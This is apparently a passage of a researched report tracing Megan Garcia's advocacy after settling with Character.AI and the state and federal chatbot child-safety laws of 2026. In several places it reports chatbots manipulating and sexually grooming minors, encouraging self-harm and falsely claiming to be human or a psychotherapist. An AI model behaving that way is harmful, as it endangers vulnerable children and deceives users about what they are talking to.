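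Garcia probably spoke at a DeSantis event in Jacksonville on 13 March. The Florida Channel's *3/13/26 Governor's Press Conference* (2026) lists the event but doesn't name her. If she did speak, she was appealing to the House on the last day of its regular session. The state Senate had passed the AI bill 35–2 on 4 March, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, wanted to leave AI to the federal government, as WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026) reported. The sponsor of the House version had already said it wouldn't get a hearing. The Florida Senate records that the bill died on 13 March, and WLRN (2026) reported in late April that DeSantis was blaming House Republicans for killing it again in a special session.

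Perez doubted that Florida could regulate technology at all. "Even old-school tech, we haven't been able to get right," he said in Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026). Garcia's story was unlikely to change his mind, because he wasn't denying that chatbots could hurt children. Garcia, who had opposed federal preemption in 2025, needed him to allow a vote, and he never did.

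The Florida bill also fit awkwardly with her other demands. DeSantis had said in December that parents would be able to read their children's chats, set the hours when a child could use a chatbot, and be notified if the child's behaviour was concerning. Garcia had asked the US Senate for similar access and alerts. But she had little faith in parental controls, and in April she signed a letter criticising bills that leave most of the work to families. She may have preferred this bill to no law. A separate Florida bill on companion chatbots never got out of a state Senate committee.

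### The letter to four senators

Other parents were also active that March. The New York Times report reprinted in The Star describes a protest on Capitol Hill for a stronger Kids Online Safety Act, and parents gathering outside a Los Angeles courthouse during a trial over social media addiction. One of them, Lori Schott, slept outside the court overnight to get a seat for the testimony of Instagram's head. The article also describes how Garcia met these parents, but it doesn't report that she attended either event.

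In April, days before the Senate Judiciary Committee was due to vote on the GUARD Act, Garcia, Matthew and Maria Raine, and Furniss petitioned senators in a letter that hundreds of other people had signed, Axios reported. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, said more than 400 parents, including Garcia, had signed it. The group's director, Sacha Haworth, had disagreed with Garcia about California's SB 243, but they agreed on the GUARD Act.

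The families addressed the letter to the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on two committees:

- Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Dick Durbin of Illinois, on the Judiciary Committee;
- Ted Cruz of Texas and Maria Cantwell of Washington, on the Commerce Committee.

They asked the senators to advance strong protections for children and not to let a weaker bill replace the GUARD Act. Judiciary was an obvious choice because it was about to vote. Commerce mattered because Cruz, its chairman and one of the letter's four recipients, had introduced the rival CHATBOT Act with Brian Schatz only days earlier. The families didn't name that bill, but they seemed to have it in mind when they criticised proposals built on "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support".

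The parents had a reason to be suspicious of the CHATBOT Act because OpenAI supported it, though a company can support a bill that also protects children. Their stronger objection is that such proposals leave most of the burden on families. Garcia, for example, hadn't known enough about Character.AI to see a need for the bill's "family accounts". But the bill would also limit manipulative features and ban targeted advertising to minors, neither of which would depend on parents.

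"For us, this issue is not abstract," the families wrote. They asked the senators to think about families like theirs when choosing between the bills. This is a limited argument for the GUARD Act, since a parent's loss shows what is at stake but not which bill would work better. It may have been more persuasive to senators who already wanted to act and were deciding how far to go.

### Did she testify on 30 April?

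Garcia went to Washington for the Senate committee's vote on the GUARD Act on 30 April. National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) reports that she was in the room with the Raines and Furniss. The committee approved the bill 22–0.

Koch (2026), in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, reported for Fox News that Garcia was among the relatives who "testified Thursday", but the official record doesn't support this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) shows that the senators met to vote on nominees and bills, and it lists no witnesses. Such meetings don't normally include testimony.

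Other accounts help to explain the mistake. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's sponsor, shared testimonials from families who were present. The parents "watched" the vote, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Koch also wrote that Fox had obtained the families' testimonies exclusively, which suggests she was working from written statements.

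The words Koch attributed to Garcia weren't new either. Koch reported that Garcia told the committee chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" Sewell. Local 10 had reported the same accusation in February and correctly traced it to her testimony in Congress the previous year.

The evidence shows only that Garcia sat in the audience while Hawley used the families' accounts to argue for his bill. Testifying that day would have shown that she was willing to repeat her most serious accusations before Congress less than four months after settling with Character.AI.

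It is hard to tell how much the parents' presence affected the result. Eight of the committee's 22 members were already sponsoring the bill, and a ninth joined them at the meeting. Keri Rodrigues, the president of the National Parents Union, credited parents who "refused to shut up and go away". Some senators voted yes with reservations. Cruz, for example, hadn't accepted the families' case for a strict age limit. Right after the vote, he called for changes to the ban, saying that a school in Texas had achieved extraordinary results by using AI with children.

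### From July to December

On 28 July Garcia appeared with Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., in *AI Warning* (2026), a news report by the Christian Broadcasting Network (CBN). The full headline presents it as "A Christian Family's Message to Parents", and the introduction describes Sewell as a caring, bright teenager who loved spending time with his family. Garcia's earlier religious audiences had been mostly Catholic, and CBN gave her a way to reach evangelical families too. Parents could act on her warning at home whether or not the bills in Florida and Washington passed.

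After that, the public record has no clear account of another appearance by her before December, and little about what her foundation did during the year. She may have done a good deal in private, since meetings with families, schools or legislators' staff are often not made public. Her remark in March about contacting legislators around the country suggests some work of this kind, but nobody has reported which states were involved or what resulted.

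Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. In an article on the filing, Dupré wrote that Garcia's lawsuit had set off a wave of litigation, and she began her later history of the company's collapse with the suit. Garcia doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the bankruptcy. She had told the Senate that no company should claim to own a child's last thoughts, but there is no known statement from her on the sale of users' conversations.

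Her silence is hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that she was satisfied with how the company had behaved. The settlement may limit what she can say about the company, or her lawyers may have advised her to stay out of the bankruptcy. She may have spoken to reporters who didn't print her comments.

She also hasn't made any widely reported statement about the lawsuits against OpenAI since the settlement. The closest she came was the April letter, which she sent with the Raines while their case against the company was still attracting attention. By signing it, she supported the law they wanted but didn't comment on the facts of their case.

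### What changed in her message

The clearest change is in how she described Sewell's death. In September 2025 she told the US Senate that it resulted from "prolonged abuse" by chatbots. In March 2026, according to Citizen Portal, she said that he died "after a prolonged engagement with an AI companion chatbot". The second description is much milder. She didn't say that the engagement caused his death, and she didn't name Character.AI, which she had named at the DeSantis event in December.

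The settlement could explain the change, because a careful lawyer might avoid naming the company even if the terms allowed it. But Garcia was also asking for a law that would cover every chatbot company, so she had less reason to single one out. A machine-written summary of one speech isn't enough to tell, and it may have left out a mention of the company. Kelly still named Character.AI when she spoke for Garcia in February.

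The April letter was harsher and had a broader target. The families wrote that "Big Tech" had deliberately designed products to "addict, manipulate, exploit, and abuse children and teens". Garcia had used similar language about Character.AI in her first interviews. Now she and parents who blamed other companies for harm to their children were applying it to the industry.

"Big Tech" is a useful political target because voters and senators of both parties already distrust it, but it is a less exact description of what happened to Sewell. Character Technologies was a start-up, and the settlement did not resolve Google's responsibility for its app. The word "deliberately" also implies a motive, which would need evidence from each company.

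After the settlement, Garcia's targets changed more than her demands. She had already been asking Congress for rules that would apply to every company, and she had supported the GUARD Act. She had also spoken at a news conference on AI on 28 October 2025, around the time Hawley introduced the bill. The bill doesn't give families the right to sue that she had asked for, so by supporting it she accepted a compromise in Washington, as she had in California.

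Garcia's known audiences were narrower in 2026 than in 2025, when she spoke to the BBC, testified in California and Washington, and travelled to Rome. After the settlement, most of her known work was aimed at lawmakers who were about to vote. The main exception was the CBN interview. The change may partly reflect what reporters chose to cover, since they had fewer reasons to ask her about the case with no trial ahead. She could also no longer use the lawsuit to obtain new evidence about Character.AI.

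Garcia had practical reasons to look beyond Character.AI. Dupré reported in October that Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI founder whose interviews Garcia had quoted to the Senate, now works at OpenAI. The law Garcia wanted would apply to both companies, whereas a private agreement over Character.AI gives parents no assurance about the chatbots he might work on at OpenAI.

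## Which demands have become law?

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the chatbot bills that Garcia and the other parents support. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and California had already strengthened its own. Demands for a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot isn't human have spread furthest, while age limits and testing before release have made much less progress. In Colorado, some bereaved parents fought a bill that its sponsors presented as child protection, because the parents thought it would mainly protect the companies.

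### The GUARD Act

Garcia spoke at the press conference on 28 October 2025 where Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. Fox News reported that she had read hundreds of messages between Sewell and various characters. She said that as an adult she could recognise manipulative tactics such as love bombing (showering someone with affection to gain influence over them), but she wouldn't expect a 14-year-old to. She said an adult who wrote such messages to a child would be in jail, whereas with a chatbot "there is no criminal culpability. But there should be."

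Character.AI told Fox News that it was reviewing the bill and would have more to announce in the coming weeks. It announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors the next day.

The bill would partly meet Garcia's demands by creating two federal crimes. One is to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit violence. The only punishment would be a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. Prosecutors would have to prove what a company knew or ignored, a question the court never decided in Garcia's own case.

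#### Which chatbots does it cover?

The committee-approved version in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) is stricter on companion chatbots than on others. The required notices and the ban on posing as a human or a licensed professional would apply to almost any chatbot that writes its own replies. Only companion chatbots would need user accounts and age verification and be closed to minors.

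Hawley's original bill was broader in most respects:

| Subject | Bill of October 2025 | Bill that the committee approved |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any covered chatbot | Users of companion chatbots |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Who can commit the crimes | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot | Anyone who offers one to the public |
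| Crime concerning suicide | Encouraging it, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Adults lost the most protection in the rewrite. The original crime of encouraging suicide would have covered users of any age, which was Matthew Raine's main concern. The new age check is easier to defend, since an adult who only wants help with a spreadsheet wouldn't normally have to show ID. Some reports on the vote still described the old bill. For example, K-12 Dive, an education news site, gave the fine as $100,000 and wrote that all chatbot users would have to verify their age.

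The sponsors seem to expect a constitutional challenge. Their bill declares that protecting children from companion chatbots is "a compelling governmental interest", which courts require before they let a law restrict speech based on its content. The rewrite also added a clause that would keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part.

The US attorney general could sue companies for civil penalties and restitution, but state attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to stop. Nhando describes the states as the only enforcers, though the text gives the federal government the larger role. Families would therefore depend heavily on the Justice Department's interest in these cases.

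#### What it leaves out

The GUARD Act doesn't require a crisis protocol, although Garcia had asked the Senate for one. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90 per cent confidence. As Nhando points out, the bill wouldn't require a company to act on such messages. A company might still act for fear of prosecution, but only if it thought its chatbot was pushing minors towards suicide. The attorney general couldn't require a protocol by regulation, because the rewritten bill forbids any requirement it doesn't expressly authorise.

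It doesn't require safety testing before release either. It also doesn't specify whether Section 230, the liability shield for online services, covers a chatbot's own replies, so the courts would still have to decide.

#### The vote and the lobbying

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with Garcia in the audience. Hawley shared the families' accounts and then said, "This has got to stop," according to Medill (2026), Northwestern University's student news service. The printed bill lists 19 co-sponsors from both parties.

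The industry was less united than the committee. NetChoice, whose members include large technology companies, criticised the bill, and OpenAI welcomed the rival CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent for users aged 13 to 17 and a parent-managed account for younger children. But it explicitly exempts companies from having to verify anyone's age. Nhando notes that a child who gives a false birth date would therefore miss most of its protections. The CHATBOT Act also covers only platforms whose main function is a chatbot, which could exclude chatbots built into social networks.

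It isn't clear which companies asked for which changes to the GUARD Act. Limiting age verification to companion chatbots removed a large burden from companies that make general assistants, but it also addressed complaints from civil liberties groups with no commercial interest.

On 11 May the committee sent the bill to the full Senate, where it became number 406 on the list of bills ready for consideration. There was no sign of a floor vote by early December. If the bill isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

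### Lawsuits and preemption

If the GUARD Act passed, a family like Garcia's would still need state law to sue. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would let adults and children harmed by an AI system bring a federal product liability claim. It wouldn't bar anyone from using a chatbot or require age checks, but the risk of losing in court would give companies a reason to make their products safer.

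The two bills could work well together, because age verification might prevent some harm and the right to sue would give families a remedy when it failed. But the AI LEAD Act hasn't become law either. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat floated a draft in October 2026 that would also make it easier to sue AI developers. The CHATBOT Act also includes a right to sue, with damages of up to $5,000 per violation according to Nhando, which makes it stronger than the GUARD Act in this respect.

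Senators introduced more bills during the summer. On 23 June John Curtis and Adam Schiff, who were already sponsoring the CHATBOT Act, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, another set of rules on children's safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bills show that both parties want to act, but having several also lets senators support child safety without agreeing on one.

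The older campaign over social media got further. On 29 June the House passed a package of child safety measures by a large majority (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the committee advanced four bills that day, some dealing with chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

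#### The September draft

Federal preemption of state AI laws was still a threat in the autumn. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override those laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Nhando had listed its absence as a gap in both the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act.

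This would be a difficult trade-off for the parents. A federal duty of care could protect children in states that have passed no protections of their own, including Florida. But if the override of state laws covered child safety, it could remove the crisis protocols that twelve states have adopted and the right to sue under California's SB 243. Garcia told the Senate in 2025 that she opposed preemption, but Congress was offering no federal standard in return at the time.

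The GUARD Act, by contrast, preserves state laws that protect users at least as well. The CHATBOT Act also preserves stronger state laws, but Nhando warns that its wording may not cover separate injury lawsuits under state law, such as the one Garcia filed.

### What twelve states require

Lawmakers in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most didn't become law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a comparison dated 1 September by three lawyers connected with the firm DLA Piper, lists laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii. Nine more take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

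All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Washington's goes furthest because it also requires companies to stop a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states prohibit such claims only when the user is a minor.

All twelve laws also require a crisis protocol, and most bar a company from offering its chatbot in the state without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon add steps for users who repeatedly show signs of a crisis, and Oregon requires companies to base the extra help on "clinical best practices". Extra help could matter in a case like Adam Raine's, in which referrals alone failed.

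Ten of the states, all but New York and Rhode Island, have extra rules for minors. These rules generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features such as points or rewards that keep children chatting, as well as tools that let parents manage privacy settings and screen time. Most apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, so it can't ignore obvious signs of a child's age. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, although Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

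Connecticut's law is the closest to a ban. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that the chatbot was capable of certain harmful interactions. California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed, used a similar test. He feared it would lead companies to shut out all minors, and it is not yet known whether they will do so in Connecticut.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026, voting unanimously to bar companion chatbots for everyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill, S 9051, also needed the governor's signature, and it is unclear whether it received one, although Tech Times' headline, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), implies that the ban is already law.

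Florida isn't among the twelve states. Its bill failed in March despite Garcia's appeal, so children there get similar protections only if a company chooses to follow another state's chatbot rules everywhere.

### California's second round

Newsom had promised to work on a new bill after the veto, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119. Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026) calls it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), the law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot, requires built-in mental health resources and makes companies write safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents. A company that fails to act could be liable in court.

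SB 1119's most important addition for Garcia's campaign is the alert to parents. SB 243 only requires companies to refer suicidal users to help, and Garcia had complained that Character.AI never alerted an adult about Sewell. The alert still depends on the chatbot detecting the danger and the company knowing how to reach a parent.

OpenAI supported SB 1119, which is named after a boy whose parents were suing the company, and said that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Its support is less surprising given that it had promised in September 2025 to contact parents or the authorities in similar cases. The law makes part of that promise a legal duty for both OpenAI and its competitors.

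The time limits partly replace the clause on addictive design that Padilla dropped from SB 243. They limit how long a session lasts but not how engaging the chatbot can be. On the same day, Newsom signed a stricter law for social media, which requires companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

He also signed SB 867, another of Padilla's bills, which imposes a four-year ban on making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says that researchers had found such toys discussing sex in detail and telling children where to find knives or matches. The Assembly passed the bill 74–1. Of the new laws, this one comes closest to Garcia's principle that companies should show a product is safe for children before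 selling it. The ban covers only toys, so a 15-year-old can still use a companion chatbot on a phone.

California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, unless the text sets another date. The outcome of two other bills, SB 300 and AB 2023, is unclear. Lawmakers had paired AB 2023 with SB 1119.

### Why did bereaved parents oppose a chatbot bill?

The Colorado General Assembly's record of the House committee hearing on HB26-1263, the state's chatbot bill, lists Cynthia Montoya as a witness against it. Her daughter Juliana Peralta had died at 13 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Montoya had seemed a likely supporter because the bill would require a crisis protocol and protect minors from sexual content. Dawn Reinfeld of Blue Rising, a nonprofit that campaigns with bereaved parents, also testified against it. Both women returned for the Senate committee's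 hearing.

Montoya objected mainly to two phrases in the law. It requires "technically feasible measures" to keep sexual content from minors and "reasonable measures" to prevent harm (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). Montoya thinks this wording lets technology companies decide what is reasonable or feasible, according to Denver7, a local television station. If companies can't stop their products from exploiting children, she said in a statement in the Miami Herald, "they need to keep them off the shelves".

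Her reading is too pessimistic about the word "reasonable", because a court or regulator can disagree with a company about what it means. Negligence law depends on the same word, and Garcia's own lawsuit relied on it. "Technically feasible" is more troubling because no known filter can guarantee that a language model will never produce a sexual reply, so a company could argue that it had done all that the technology allowed. Montoya would answer that such a product isn't ready for children.

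Some opponents thought Colorado would be better off with no law. In Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an advocate who testified alongside Montoya called the bill "worse than doing nothing" and blamed Big Tech for pushing similar bills around the country. Lori Schott, one of the parents who had protested in Washington the previous December, also testified. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was tracking a similar bill in Hawaii, worried that legislators would "feel like they did their job" and move on. A company could also tell a jury it had met the state's standard, which wouldn't usually end a lawsuit but might help its defence.

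#### Google and the Oregon model

The opponents' suspicions grew because the Colorado bill resembled bills in other states. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with Oregon's SB 1546, which had just passed. The six bills had a similar structure to Oregon's, but most added provisions that favoured the companies. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text during a hearing.

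Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* repeated an accusation by parents and advocates that Google's lobbyists had written the Colorado bill. The public evidence doesn't establish this. Legislators often copy from one another, and Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the bill, told KUNC (2026) that he had used parts of other states' measures. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". Google didn't respond to Transformer's questions.

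*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation from September, added to the case against the company by reporting that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products. Companies routinely comment on bills that affect them, and they know more than legislators about how their systems work. The parents' complaint is stronger when it concerns specific clauses, because anyone can read those and judge whom they help.

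#### Exempted products

Every bill that Transformer examined, except Georgia's, exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could include popular chatbots from Meta and Google. The risk to a child doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has its own app, and Meta's leaked guidelines on "romantic or sensual" conversations led to Hawley's investigation.

A narrower exemption makes sense for a shop's returns assistant or a limited character in a video game. Tobey and colleagues found exemptions for business or other narrow uses in every state except Hawaii. The lawyers Fox and Shah (2026) suggest in their title, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, that exemptions will matter a great deal in Colorado too.

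#### Enforcement by attorneys general

The most restrictive bills let only the state attorney general enforce them. The industry has long argued that letting private parties sue under such laws leads to frivolous lawsuits. But an attorney general has many other responsibilities, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told Transformer that the office often has to ask legislators for money.

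Colorado's figures support his concern. In July the legislature's staff estimated that the new law would lead to no extra state spending or staff (Colorado General Assembly (2026)). Enforcement also affects the dispute over wording, because a jury may decide whether a company's measures were reasonable if families can sue. Otherwise, the question may never come up unless a state lawyer has time to pursue it.

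#### "Actual knowledge" of a user's age

Some of the bills protected a minor only if the company was sure of the user's age. Hawaii's, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's applied to "an account holder who is a minor", which could leave out a child using a free chatbot without an account. Jaisimha called such provisions a "technical loophole".

The Chamber of Progress objected from the other side, fearing that even Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behaviour. Bagchi said there was no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". Much the same argument had taken place in California over SB 243.

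Colorado's final law partly settled this by requiring companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate a user's age or age range. An estimate is less intrusive than an ID check but will sometimes be wrong. Companies in Colorado can't avoid their duties by declining to ask users their age, so the objection about actual knowledge is weaker there than it was against SB 243.

#### The sponsors and the governor

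Camacho argued that a chatbot, "unlike a real person", has no legal duty to consider a user's well-being, and that Colorado law did not address it. He defended "reasonable measures" as a familiar legal standard, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. House Republicans also wanted clearer rules, but their amendments failed, including one to define "grooming behavior".

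Colorado Senate Democrats used a story very like Sewell's to support the bill. Their *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee* mentions a 14-year-old who died after a chatbot engaged in sexual role play and falsely claimed to be a psychotherapist. Garcia's account therefore probably helped the bill, which another bereaved mother was trying to stop.

The Senate passed the bill 24–11. Montoya asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it, but he signed it on 29 May, joined by students and community groups that had supported it. Those groups saw the bill very differently from Montoya, as the title of Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) shows. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

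The state attorney general, Phil Weiser, proposed detailed rules in August, though the law didn't require him to. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the rules would clarify companies' duties, including what goes in their annual reports. In October, while running for governor, Weiser appeared with parents from Blue Rising who want legislators to strengthen the law in 2027.

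California's experience suggests that a weak law doesn't always prevent a stronger one. Critics had also called SB 243 worse than nothing, but less than eleven months after signing it, Newsom signed SB 1119. But California had two determined legislators and a governor who had promised another bill. Colorado's parents have to find that support again, and legislators who have just passed a law may not want to reopen it.

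### The demands and the laws

The table covers the parents' main demands as of early December 2026. "The nine states" are those whose companion chatbot laws take effect in 2027.

| Demand | In force | Passed, not yet in force | Pending or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion chatbots for minors | None | Connecticut, if certain harms are foreseeable | GUARD Act; New York's S 9051, whose signature is unclear |
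| Age verification | None | Colorado and Georgia require only an age estimate | GUARD Act |
| Testing before release | None known | None known for apps; California's SB 867 pauses sales of chatbot toys | Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models |
| Crisis protocol | New York, California, Hawaii | The nine states | Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act requires one |
| Alert to parents | None known | California's SB 1119 | None known |
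| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | New York, California, Hawaii | The nine states | GUARD Act |
| No chatbots posing as therapists | Nevada, Utah and Illinois, in laws on mental health chatbots | Colorado and some others | GUARD Act |
| No sexual content for minors | California, in part; Hawaii | Most of the nine states | GUARD Act |
| Right to sue | California's SB 243 | SB 1119 adds duties that could lead to liability | AI LEAD Act; CHATBOT Act; House draft of October 2026 |
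| No forced arbitration | None known | None known | None known |
| Parents' access to chats | None known | Most of the nine states require parental controls, which may not include chats | CHATBOT Act |
| No preemption | No federal law overrides the state chatbot laws | None | The GUARD Act would keep laws at least as protective; the September Senate draft would override state AI laws |
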